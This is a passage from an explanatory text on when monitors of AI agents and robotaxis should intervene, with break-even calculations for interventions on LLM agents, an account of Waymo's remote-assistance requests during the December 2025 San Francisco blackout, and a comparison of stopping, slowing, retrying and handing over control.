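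On questions that require reading several documents, interventions lowered the accuracy of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to about 38% at best. Qwen-3-8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 55%, and GLM-4.7's stayed at 70%. Interventions helped a little on simulated household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed. Qwen-3-8B's success rate on these tasks rose from 6% to 9%.

The researchers explain the pattern with a simple rule. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that interventions turn into successes, and d the share of successes that they turn into failures. Then:

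change in success rate = p · r − (1 − p) · d

The predicted gain is positive only if the agent's failure rate p is greater than d / (r + d). In a 50-task pilot on the household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervening would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, so the predicted gain is 4.5 percentage points. With the same r and d, intervening on an agent that failed only 40% of its tasks would lower its success rate by 29 percentage points.

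r and d are hard to carry over to other tasks, partly because they include luck. According to Vasudev and colleagues, always picking the better of two ordinary runs would raise Qwen-3-8B's score on the document questions from 57% to 68%. So about 11% of questions go wrong in the first run and right in the second, and about as many do the opposite. Comparing two such runs would give an r of 26% and a d of 19% without any intervention. The luck cancels out in the overall change, but only at the failure rate where the operator measured it.

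Most of the harm on the document questions came from interrupting the agent at all, not from bad predictions. Qwen-3-8B scored 49% with interventions at random moments, as frequent as the critic's, 51% with the critic's own interventions, and 53% when the critic could intervene only after step 5. The harm came almost entirely from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded immediately. After one rollback, the agent often abandoned a correct answer and started searching, which triggered more interventions.

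Choosing among finished runs avoids this. Always picking the better of two runs would have gained 7 to 11 points, compared with 4 to 8 for intervening based on perfect failure predictions. But it requires running the task twice, and side effects often make that impossible.

Interventions can work much better if the monitor learns where advice helps instead of where failure is likely. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) replayed 1,864 runs by two agents. They added four kinds of advice at every step except the last and ran each of the roughly 82,000 continuations to the end. The signals that best predicted failure were not the best at locating moments when advice would help. The correlation between the signals' rankings on these two measures was −0.12 for one agent and −0.41 for the other. On one set of tasks, the first visible mistake tended to come in the last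 third of a run, while advice helped most in the middle.

The monitor uses 14 uncertainty scores to predict how much advice would help the agent at each step. It intervenes only when the predicted benefit exceeds a threshold meant to leave a minimum share of successful runs (from 70% to 95%) alone. This raised task scores in all 12 settings, by 1 to 26 points and 7.8 on average. Always intervening once per run lowered one agent's AppWorld score by 9.9 points.

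Li, Duan and colleagues had to replay runs for each agent, set of tasks and kind of advice. An operator can't replay runs for a situation nobody has anticipated, and that is where a novelty alarm would be most useful.

### Requests for help in the San Francisco blackout

Waymo's driverless taxis can ask a remote human assistant for advice. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car asked an assistant to confirm that it could go.

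Waymo (2026) told its California regulator in a filing that a car in this position waits until somebody answers. The wait is usually short, and the first hours of the blackout passed without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. City officials and reporters later mistook the number of stops for the number of cars, and spoke of more than 1,500 stalled cars. Some of the stops were in traffic rather than at dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. A 911 dispatcher spent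 53 minutes on hold with the company, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

A single car's request for confirmation was probably sensible, but problems arose because many cars met the same unfamiliar situation at once. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. Suppose each assistant handles two requests a minute, for a total of 140, and 100 normally arrive. If cars ask independently, the number of requests varies by only about 10 from minute to minute and almost never reaches 140. If a blackout raises the number to 150 a minute, 300 cars are waiting after half an hour, and each new request takes more than two minutes to reach an assistant.

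A test that gives one agent its own expert, as in CoinRun, can't reveal this problem. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent. Another shared problem arose in November 2026, when a storm in the same city left several Waymo cars stuck on flooded streets and the company paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

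Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The alert is itself a behavioural signal, computed from a whole fleet. A hundred similar requests within minutes are good evidence that something has changed, even though one alone may mean very little. However, sending fewer requests removes a check on cars that have misread the junction.

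Public accounts don't explain what triggers a request, which could be a spread-out action distribution, a separate novelty detector or a rule about dark traffic signals. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often humans help their cars. The blackout therefore shows what can happen after a request, but not how well a car's behaviour indicates that a situation is unfamiliar.

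### When to stop, slow down, retry or hand over

Stopping is the simplest response to an alarm, and it suits a robot arm above a table. Whether it suits a vehicle depends on where the vehicle is. In the earlier example, the delivery robot lost 2 points for stopping and 100 for failing. In a lift doorway, it might lose 30 points for stopping, so it should stop there only if the chance of failure exceeds 30%, instead of 2%. It would be better still to roll out into the lobby and stop there.

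In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) describes such a fallback for Aurora's driverless trucks. Interiano writes that a truck's safety should not depend on a reply, and that if nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose their connection. In the blackout, however, the connection worked but replies were slow, and some cars waited where they were.

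Slowing down is often the best first response to danger, or to an unfamiliar situation that might be dangerous. It reduces the harm of a collision, gives a helper time to respond, and does little harm if the alarm is false. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained cautious agents that slowed down when obstacles appeared on the road. Slowing down is less useful on a motorway, where a slow vehicle endangers the traffic behind it, and it does not help when an agent pursues the wrong goal without hesitation.

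Retrying makes sense when a failure came from bad luck, such as a slippery object or a poor grip. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of success, a second one raises the total to 84%. If the robot fails because it has never learned to handle the object, the second attempt will probably fail in the same way, so an alarm that indicates only novelty is a poor reason to retry. Retrying also can't help when the first failure does lasting damage, as a fall down the stairs might.

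Handing over control suits unfamiliar situations best, because a person may know what the policy never learned. But the helper needs enough time and enough control. Giving the helper control for a single step barely helped the CoinRun agent once it stood at the wall, and the warnings in Beamrider came a fraction of a second before the loss. Helpers also make mistakes. The Senate report describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information.

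Some requests need no answer. Waymo wrote in its reply to Senator Markey, printed with Aurora's, that its cars request context even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests before a human replies. Such requests do little harm as long as the car can keep moving. If the car has to wait, every unnecessary request becomes a false alarm that causes a delay, and the break-even calculation applies to it.

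The fallback can also fail in an unfamiliar situation. A car that pulls over must still identify which part of the road is safe to stop on, and it may be unable to do that on a flooded street.
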